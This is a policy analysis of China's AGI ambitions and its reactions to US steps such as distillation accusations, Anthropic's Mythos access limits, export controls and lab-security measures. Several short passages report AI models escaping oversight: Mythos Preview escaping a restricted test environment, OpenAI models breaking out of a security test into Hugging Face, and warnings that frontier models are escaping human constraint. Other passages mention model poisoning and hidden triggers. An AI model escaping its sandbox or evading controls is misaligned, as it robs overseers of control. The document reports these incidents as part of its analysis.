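- They release most of their leading models openly, and developers have now downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.
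- Chinese firms are also putting AI into cars, phones, delivery vehicles and humanoid robots faster than most American firms.

Chan draws on products, downloads and technical reports, which are good evidence of what companies do but weaker evidence of why they do it. A lab racing to AGI with too few chips would also work on efficiency. Chan himself attributes the Chinese approach partly to American export controls and a shortage of money, and partly to government policy.

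The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* made a similar argument in September 2025. It contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and called the story of a two-sided race misleading. The essay was published six months before the 15th Five-Year Plan, so it does not cover the plan's new wording on AGI.

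Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*. One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, said that Xi Jinping sees AI as helping a huge range of industries, and that Chinese leaders now care about it far more than any other technology. He said that China's leaders, unlike Americans, do not judge each development by whether it brings AGI closer. This is an informed outsider's judgement, but it fits the AI+ plan of 2025, whose targets were for adoption. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* adds that the plan mentions neither competition nor the United States.

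American Affairs also notes that China's national AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), while the four largest American cloud companies had, by Chan's count, announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. That comparison understates China's effort because it sets one state fund against private investment, and Bank of China alone has announced 1 trillion yuan of AI funding. Local incentives are more informative. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model open source and five times as much for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry, so city officials evidently value practical use. But Hangzhou also pays up to 60% of a company's computing costs, which could help an AGI project as easily as a factory tool.

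### The case that AGI has become a state goal

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) that Beijing treats wide use of AI and frontier research as parts of one project. In his view, wide use brings revenue and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China capabilities that foreigners cannot withhold. If he is right, none of the evidence about robots, downloads and adoption targets suggests that China lacks interest in AGI.

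Johnson's case is based on official documents and is strongest for the city of Beijing. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the city and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans. In May 2023 the city government issued measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems.

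Other items on Johnson's list are less convincing. Contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui had "general artificial intelligence" in their names, but they were for applications, and the Anhui organisers offered subsidies to projects that moved to the province. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China should *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi* (占领先机、赢得优势) in AI. Johnson translates this first as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and later, more mildly, as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". He takes the speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI, though none of the passages he quotes mention it. He also writes that the AI+ plan "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark, but the plan's targets were only for adoption.

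### The wording of the 15th Five-Year Plan

Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", but *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can refer to AGI in the strict sense or just to AI with many uses.

| Chinese term | English renderings | Where it appears |
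|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) | AGI, or general-purpose AI | AIDP (2017); Beijing measures (2023); 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) |
| 通用大模型 (*tongyong da moxing*) | General-purpose large models | Industry ministry meeting (June 2025); 15th Five-Year Plan |
| 超级人工智能 (*chaoji rengong zhineng*) | Superintelligence | Chinese debate on AI risk |
| 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) | Intelligence explosion, or burst | *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal (November 2026) |

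In 2017 the State Council used the first term once, in a passage on mathematical models and theory. Johnson quotes the passage as a sign that general intelligence was already a research target, but writes two pages later that policy in those years did not yet use the term. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks readers in 2017 could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI.

In the ChinaTalk article *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that this reading no longer works for the March 2026 plan. The planners asked researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" through AI that handles several kinds of data, agents, robots and groups of cooperating machines. In the next sentence, they called for progress on general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*) and industry-specific models. If "Artificial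 General Intelligence" also meant versatile software, they would have been asking for nearly the same thing twice.

That is persuasive about what the words mean. It also weakens some of Johnson's evidence. He counted a 2025 industry ministry instruction about *tongyong da moxing* as part of the pursuit of AGI, but the plan treats such models as a separate track.

The wording is much weaker evidence of commitment. The planners wrote "explore", set no date or target, and left AGI out of the plan's summary. Qian considers Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in the idea but not convinced by it. She adds that many Chinese specialists in AI governance still think only DeepSeek, and perhaps Zhipu, are really pursuing AGI.

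Chinese scientists may also be aiming for a different kind of AI. American labs expect AI to automate coding and then AI research, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Many of the Chinese researchers Qian cites think that human-level intelligence requires a body. In their loop, a model perceives the world, predicts what an action will do, acts through a robot and learns from the result. This would be far slower than a software loop. It also suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, so Qian suspects that the theory reflects both the chip shortage and sincere belief. The robots that Chan counts as part of a different race could therefore also be steps towards AGI.

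Even Chinese experts who use "AGI" in its strong sense do not necessarily expect a decisive moment. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a dialogue with Peng, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes AGI as an information-processing tool, close to or at human level, with very wide uses. He worries instead about superintelligence, which he thinks people might be unable to understand or control. A government that shared his view could eagerly fund AGI as an industrial technology without thinking that coming second would be a disaster.

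### What the lab founders want

Company leaders speak about AGI much more openly than officials do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met investors privately for nearly four hours in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li Lei and Wen Menghua, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI, that its products are by-products, and that a full turn to making money was very far off. These remarks deserve more weight than a conference speech because he was asking for money while promising to put off profits.

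His route to AGI is also closer to the American one than Qian's account suggests. iFeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) summarises it as reasoning models, then agents, then models that keep learning, then a "singularity", and only then robots. Liang expected that a model that keeps learning would develop its own successor. He put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, about a twentieth of what its American rivals had, and thought China was 12 to 18 months behind.

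Lin (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出*, quotes Liang as saying that larger models work better and that DeepSeek stopped at its current size only because it had run out of resources. This is evidence against the view that Chinese labs build efficient models because they have different aims. With more chips, DeepSeek would apparently do much of what American labs do.

Yet Liang did not seem to believe in the dominance doctrine. He wanted to cut the gap with the United States to six months and then to three, which would still leave the US ahead. He promised to release his strongest models openly, and said that history would abandon anyone who tried to keep the benefits of AI for themselves. Martin Chorzempa, one of the experts Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe, but says they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American alignment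 and security work.

In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson cites this as a sign that the Party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary. But Alibaba sells cloud computing and gains from excitement about AI, so Wu's speech is poor evidence of what officials think.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, raised HK$31.4 billion in July 2026 by selling new shares and promised to spend it all by the end of 2027. Two days later its co-founder Tang Jie announced a two-year plan to concentrate resources on long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, "complete self-training" and safety, according to Zimubang's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang has since called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it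 could weaken human oversight.

Other labs do similar work without mentioning recursive self-improvement. Qian gives two examples. A system at a state-backed institute in Shanghai found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and MiniMax, which has a reputation as a commercial company, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Searching speeches and plans for "AGI" could miss much of this work.

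The Chinese commentator Zhou Li presents low prices and open weights as the Chinese path in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026). Zhou says Chinese models can cost a tenth as much to run as comparable closed American models, or even less. He also celebrates the performance of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that ranked fourth of 189 in an independent test in July 2026. The model's size suggests that its developer wants more than "good enough" performance.

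The state has started to invest in this ambition. Lin reports that the national AI fund joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026 at over 50 billion yuan. Liang supplied about 20 billion of that himself, and Tencent and other companies also took part. The fund was backing a company whose founder had said a month earlier that he cared only about AGI, but one investment among many does not amount to a national AGI project.

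### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion (*zhineng baofa*) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

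*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The context favours the stronger translation of *baofa*, since a burst of new products would not explain why machines should acquire goals of their own. Some Chinese readers, however, take the word more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

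This was one sentence in a long essay, in a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wanted AI to stay under human control but proposed no pause, and suggested that countries start with uncontroversial projects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay also criticised "certain countries" for repeated rounds of export controls. *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the warning 11 days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors were presumably comfortable with it. The reprint shows that the Party now lets its main theory journal discuss the idea, but not that Xi accepts it or that policy has changed.

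An earlier article suggests that some of the concern came from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market with little attention to safety. Zhong complained that an American lab had too little control over its models, but insisted that the answer was not to stop developing or using AI. Isolated networks at such labs would help prevent models from escaping as well as being stolen, and Zhong, at least, would have had little reason to object to that.

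Belief in an intelligence explosion might make China's leaders more cautious, or it might convince them that they must not come second. The *Qiushi* articles drew the cautious conclusion, but they were meant partly for foreign readers.

### Whether a race to AGI was coming anyway

Chinese labs and the Chinese state seem to want somewhat different things. Several leading labs are trying to build AGI, mostly as close followers. The central government wants self-reliance and wide use of AI above all, and since 2025 it has shown a growing but still modest interest in AGI. American Affairs similarly concludes that Beijing has not settled on a single approach.

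If so, the dates of China's older plans are not enough to dismiss the risk of escalation. They show that China would have built chips and spread AI through its economy whatever American labs did, but not that it would have raced to AGI. In Richardson's model, the same increase in US lab security adds proportionally more to a weakly driven effort than to a strongly driven one, and the Chinese government's drive towards AGI may be weak even though its drive in AI as a whole is strong.

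American conduct could then start a race that would not otherwise happen. Securing US labs might contribute even if Chinese officials did not find it threatening, because officials who were unsure whether AGI mattered might take heavy security around American models as a sign that it did. But they already have plenty of stronger signs. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and Sheehan says that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned that losing AI to China would mean that "it's all over". Better security at a private company would add little to these signs, though a secret government programme would add more.

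If China is in fact starting to race, something changed its course, and there are several candidates:

- Chinese success made AGI look attainable. Johnson notes that the Politburo held its session on AI in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model.
- Chinese scientists lobbied for it. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that act in and adapt to the physical world, briefed that same session. Qian found ideas in the 2026 plan that other leading scientists had put forward in 2024 and 2025.
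- American labs announced what they were aiming for. Sam Altman has set 2028 as OpenAI's target for AI that builds its own successor. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, describes Chinese labs as beginning to take up self-improvement after American labs had made it a priority. In March 2026 the head of Xiaomi's AI model told an audience of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the year's biggest trend.

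The first two causes are domestic, although the Chinese scientists followed American research closely. The third is a reaction to the United States' published goals and visible progress. Lab security probably did not cause any of these changes, since most American labs were only reaching SL3 at the time and none of the Chinese founders or officials quoted here gave it as a reason.

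## How China responded to steps taken around US models

In 2025 and 2026, American companies and officials took several steps to control who could use or copy the best US models. China's reactions to these steps are more relevant to lab security than its reactions to chip controls, because they concerned the models themselves. But most of the steps were access limits or accusations of copying, and only one government document dealt directly with protecting labs from theft, in a single clause.

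| US step | Chinese response | Delay | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025: Anthropic bars companies with majority Chinese ownership | A Chinese researcher quits Anthropic | Unclear | The ban, and Anthropic's language about China |
| 7 April 2026: Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to chosen partners only | Analysts in China warn of a widening gap; the security company 360 launches a rival tool | Days; 11 weeks | Exclusion from the model, and the risk of cyberattack |
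| 23 April: White House memo on distillation | Foreign ministry rejects the charge | 1 day | The charge is groundless and the US wants to contain China |
| 5 June: Presidential memorandum offers labs help with security | Fudan University academics comment; no known official reply | 19 days | Labs are moving closer to the security agencies |
| 12 June: Commerce Department bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Z.ai promotes its open model; ministries discuss limits on Chinese models | 3 days; under 4 weeks | Z.ai: access to US models can vanish. Ministries: none in public |
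| July: Treasury secretary threatens sanctions over distillation | Commerce ministry promises "all measures necessary" | Days | No evidence, and a double standard |
| September: US security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | Commerce ministry rejects the charge and threatens to retaliate | Days | The US wants to monopolise technology |
| No single step | 16 October: draft export controls on 23 AI technologies | – | National security and misuse; "routine" management |

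### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned companies

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by organisations based in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic that December, said no other frontier company had gone so far.

China seems to have made no official response to Anthropic's ban on Chinese subsidiaries. However, asiabits' *Chinese AI star leaves Anthropic over China rhetoric* reports that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left the company after less than a year, citing the ban and Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation". He joined Google DeepMind, so his departure did not help China's own AI programme.

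Chinese users mostly reacted calmly to the ban. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions from April 2026, notes that some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI", but programmers there still liked Anthropic's coding tool and felt no pressure to switch.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, and had escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release. Its Project Glasswing programme instead gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and other partners, none of them Chinese, so that they could strengthen their own defences first.

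Within days, China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC complained that Glasswing members would improve their security tools faster than Chinese companies, which had to work alone. They also complained that only members got early warnings and fixes, although Chinese banks, hospitals, energy companies and government offices run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Lohn testified to a US congressional commission in April that late fixes are dangerous because attackers can study a published patch to work out which flaw it repairs. AI shortens the time they need, he said, so the organisations that patch last are the most exposed.

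Other Chinese observers were more relaxed. The technology outlet GeekPark published a defence of Anthropic's decision, and a security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an thought it sensible to let big companies prepare first. A writer for Founder Park, a GeekPark site for entrepreneurs, was gloomier, arguing that once American labs stop selling their best models, weaker labs will be unable to distil them or even learn how they solve problems, and that the leading labs will become more secretive to prevent leaks. This is one of the few Chinese comments that directly address secrecy at American labs. The writer saw secrecy as an obstacle to catching up, not as a sign of hostile intent.

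A representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report. Anthropic refused. US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, which alarmed the White House National Security Council.

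Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, called for China to develop its own equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos model. In late June his company launched Tulongfeng, a tool for finding software flaws, and claimed it rivalled Mythos, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. Zhou sells security products to the Chinese government and large companies, so he profits from alarm about cyberattacks. The launch came only eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so 360 had probably started work on the tool before then.

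Chinese officials were still worried in August that Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They also resented that China could not use it even for ordinary purposes. They were drafting countermeasures, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Anthropic does no business in China, so sanctions would barely have hurt it.

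### The June order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered everyone outside the United States and foreign citizens inside it, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By early July Washington had lifted the controls on Fable, a model for the general public, after Anthropic added safeguards. Mythos was still available only to some trusted US organisations.

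Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai responded within three days by releasing a new version of its open model, GLM-5.2, and writing that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Its shares in Hong Kong rose by more than 30%. But Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so at that point the order had changed the company's advertising, not what it was building. The same caution applies to DeepSeek's preview of its V4 model, which came out one day after the White House memo on distillation in April.

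Officially, the order took little away from China, because Anthropic sold neither model there. It affected countries friendly to the US more, because institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had obtained access to Mythos through Glasswing. Some companies in those countries reacted much as Chinese ones did. Sakana AI in Tokyo launched an alternative to Fable in the same week as 360's tool, and the founder of Upstage, a South Korean AI company, said his country needed to become as self-reliant as possible.

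Japan and South Korea are American allies and presumably did not fear an American attack, yet companies there wanted an alternative once they lost a supplier or saw that they could lose one. A Chinese attempt to replace an American model is therefore weak evidence that China is reacting out of military fear.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the disputed practice closest to theft, because it copies some of a model's abilities, though not its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such use is hard to spot. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more accounts.

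Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added StepFun and Z.ai to the list in September. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. They said some requests passed through resellers known as "transfer stations", which help Chinese users get around geographic blocks.

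Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a November 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train an Alibaba model. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, found Chinese military researchers using outputs from American models in the same way.

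Chinese developers value what they can get from American models, but people disagree about how much they depend on it. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation, or training on another model's answers, cannot supply a new architecture or more efficient computation, areas where DeepSeek has made real advances. That seems right about architecture, but better training examples can improve a model a good deal without changing its design. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that heavy use of distillation could leave developers waiting for stronger labs to make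 breakthroughs.

#### What Chinese officials objected to

The White House released its first memo on distillation on 23 April. The next day, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the charge groundless and told Washington to stop containing Chinese technology (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026*, 2026).

The dispute sharpened after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July, accusing the United States of hegemonic behaviour, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and promising "all measures necessary" against any action that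 substantially harmed Chinese interests (full text in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September the ministry again threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

These threats were credible. In June, after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of companies with military links, China had put export controls on two American rare-earth companies. But the ministry aimed its threats at sanctions and similar measures against Chinese companies. In its July statement, it did not complain about American labs closing fraudulent accounts or watching for suspicious requests, which are the steps that protect a model.

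Chinese officials were milder in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told US Commerce Department officials that distillation was a standard technique, but that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no firm commitments, though their answer suggests that Beijing did not object to protection against copying in itself.

Some Chinese commentators did object to the monitoring. Anthropic had said it could trace requests to individual researchers at Chinese labs. A columnist for the news site Guancha, quoted in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, thought this made Anthropic the best possible advertisement for open-source AI. Users can run an open model on their own machines, where its developer cannot watch them.

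#### Why Chinese developers distil

Chip controls explain part of the Chinese demand for distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appealed to teams short of computing power because they could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. An American model answers a hard question once, and the Chinese team keeps the answer for training. Chip controls therefore seem to have strengthened Chinese efforts to get around restrictions on models. But developers with plenty of chips use distillation too. Meta highlighted its own use of the technique when it released its Muse Glimmer model in August.

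The Fudan academics expected a crackdown to leave Chinese developers short of good training data at first and then force them to innovate faster. Chinese firms restricted by the 2007 US export rule similarly filed more patents afterwards. But the academics were only forecasting, and they wanted to show that American pressure would fail.

### Chinese engineers and Anthropic

In April ChinaTalk wrote that Chinese technology media held Anthropic in slightly grudging esteem. Five months later its staff writer Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, found that the mood had turned to fury. Her main example is a blog post of 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips.

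Liu feared a future in which a few companies own the best AI and everyone else has to use feeble versions. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". He gave this as his reason for choosing DeepSeek and staying there. Comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and several prominent outlets covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down.

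Zhang traces the anger to a loss of trust. Chinese technologists came of age in an international field and believed they shared Americans' hopes and business sense. They are now discovering that some Americans think they are fighting a new Cold War. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports chip controls and has called China's ruling party the most capable threat among authoritarian governments.

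Chinese state media have encouraged the hostility. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked a policy paper in which Anthropic urged the US government to do more to slow Chinese AI. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reports that a later post by the state-linked account Yuyuantantian accused the United States of trying to impose an order that American companies had helped define.

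Liu's post is useful evidence because he works at a lab that is seriously pursuing AGI, and he says that exclusion motivates him. But he also described ordinary competition, writing that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He complained because he wanted the best AI to be open and cheap, not because of security. American companies would keep their best models closed and charge for them even if they did not fear spies.

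The change in mood between April and September may also be smaller than it looks. The April article covered journalists and analysts, while the September one started from a single viral post, which would attract readers who already felt strongly.

### China begins to guard its own models

Meanwhile, Chinese authorities were tightening control over their own AI. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other companies that had moved abroad had broken export laws. In early June they issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data, and they have restricted foreign travel by leading AI researchers.

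According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July in The Straits Times, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to China's strongest models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. They also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

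Beijing was considering making theft of AI technology a national security offence, which would be a form of hardening for its own companies. Some analysts fear that the same kind of protection would alarm Beijing if American labs adopted it. Chinese officials may judge their own precautions more kindly than American ones, as the security dilemma predicts, but they would at least recognise the ordinary reason for such precautions.

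On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the Associated Press report *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), the main AI provisions would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and exports of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. They could also restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size Kimi K3 exceeds, and of models with certain world-leading capabilities.

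Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) adds that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and that new open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately.

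The draft mostly restricts who may possess the technology and leaves foreigners fairly free to use it, whereas Anthropic's limits on Mythos restricted use. In this respect the Chinese plan is closer to hardening than to an access limit. It also suits China's commercial interests, because Chinese companies want foreign customers. Xi Jinping had committed himself to open source in a July speech, though ChinaTalk's staff debated in *Kimi and Xi* whether that commitment would last.

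These Chinese measures guard models but don't pay for the chips, researchers or training runs needed to build them, and some could slow Chinese AI down. Limits on foreign investors would leave start-ups with fewer sources of money, and the Manus order closed off one way for founders to profit from a success. In Richardson's terms, China's hardening could rise in response to American steps while its effort to build stronger models stayed the same or even fell. If both countries locked up their models, each would know less about the other's progress, but that alone would not be an arms race.

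There is less evidence that American access limits led China to build more. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that the capabilities of Mythos and similar models worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. Tulongfeng is the clearest example. There appears to be no public estimate of how much extra money or computing power went into such projects.

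### What Beijing was reacting to

Fear of what Mythos could do is the best-supported explanation for the alarm in Beijing. Reuters and Bloomberg both cited sources who said officials worried about an American cyberattack using the model. The same June order withdrew Mythos and Fable, but the reported fear was about Mythos, while the loss of Fable mostly helped Chinese companies advertise their own models. If exclusion alone had caused the alarm, both models should have caused it to a similar degree. The comparison is imperfect because Fable came back within weeks.

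Being excluded from Mythos probably made the fear worse. With access to it, Chinese companies could have searched their own systems for flaws, much as Glasswing's members did, which is why IDC's analysts complained about the danger and the exclusion together. Better lab security would not make Mythos more powerful, and it would deepen China's exclusion only if Chinese spies could otherwise have stolen the model.

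Chip curbs are a good explanation for some of the distillation, which the US agencies date to late 2024, more than a year before Mythos. They explain China's new protections less well, because keeping Manus from Meta does not make up for a lack of Nvidia chips.

China's fear of losing its own technology is a better explanation for those protections. The Manus case began when an American company bought a Chinese-founded one, and it did not depend on how well American labs guarded their models. Chinese models had also become good enough to be worth protecting. In May, a month before the order on Mythos and Fable, Chinese legal experts proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their discussion.

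The commerce ministry called the October revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. The contents partly support this, since 17 of the 40 technologies concern solar power or biomedicine. But the AI entries include using AI to find software flaws and to generate malicious code, the kinds of skill that made Mythos famous.

Beijing has used the same catalogue to respond to Washington before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the ministry added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to the list. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw the October draft as a response to Western countries' rules on AI and other key technologies. China would probably have tightened its controls anyway as its models improved, but Mythos probably influenced what went on the list and perhaps how soon.

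### Reactions to protection against theft

A memorandum that Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026 is the best available test of how China reacts to lab security itself. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The help could include sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff and strengthening the physical and cyber security of data centres. RAND thought its highest security level would probably require this kind of government help.

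There seems to have been no official Chinese reply to this clause, nor to any other American step whose only purpose was to stop theft. This supports the view that hardening provokes little reaction, but only weakly:

- The foreign ministry's April statement on distillation and the commerce ministry's July one were both answers to reporters' questions. Chinese officials may have said nothing about section 4(c) because nobody asked.
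- The partnerships were voluntary and the deadline for forming them was early October, so there was little for China to react to over the summer.
- If better security did frustrate Chinese spies, Beijing would hardly announce it. Any response would more likely appear as new hacking attempts or extra research money, with no stated reason.

The closest thing to a Chinese reaction came on 24 June from academics at Fudan University, in *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). They were concerned that the arrangement tied AI labs, cloud companies and data centre operators more closely to the national security agencies, and left companies less free to choose their partners and set their own safety limits. They did not describe vetted staff or guarded data centres as a threat.

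They had other evidence for that reading. The same memorandum ordered the military and intelligence services to adopt AI faster, and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also cites agreements made in May to run eight leading companies' AI on classified military networks. When the Fudan academics warned that other countries would feel pressure to catch up, they were writing about military and intelligence uses of AI, not about securing the labs.

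This academic commentary fits Kot's argument that outsiders judge a technology partly by how closely companies and the state work together, but a single commentary cannot show what Chinese officials think.

Lohn pointed out a different danger. Because outsiders could not try Mythos, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Companies with such models also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which makes these companies even more attractive to hackers. Lohn thought that China's incentives were mixed, because its leaders also fear that foreign models contain hidden triggers or political bias. Code that Anthropic accidentally leaked this spring included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. But the request in Singapore suggests that Beijing wanted Mythos despite these worries.

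Chinese developers who reached Claude through resellers could study its answers and train on them. Anthropic closed that route for Mythos Preview by limiting access to it. This made the weights more valuable to a spy, who could not otherwise learn from the model, but did not by itself make them harder to steal. Limiting access therefore increases the need to secure the weights. Lohn wanted Congress to demand assurances that AI developers can protect their technology before giving them public support such as energy, water and help with financing data centres.

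## What US restraint has bought

The last step in the case for securing American labs is the claim that restraint buys little. If the United States left its labs exposed to reassure China, the argument goes, China would not slow down in return. Past cases can test this, but they involve restraint of three different kinds:

- Restraint in lab security leaves models easier to steal than they need to be.
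- Restraint in denying technology means selling chips, or forgoing sanctions and export controls.
- Restraint in building AI means slowing or pausing work on stronger models.

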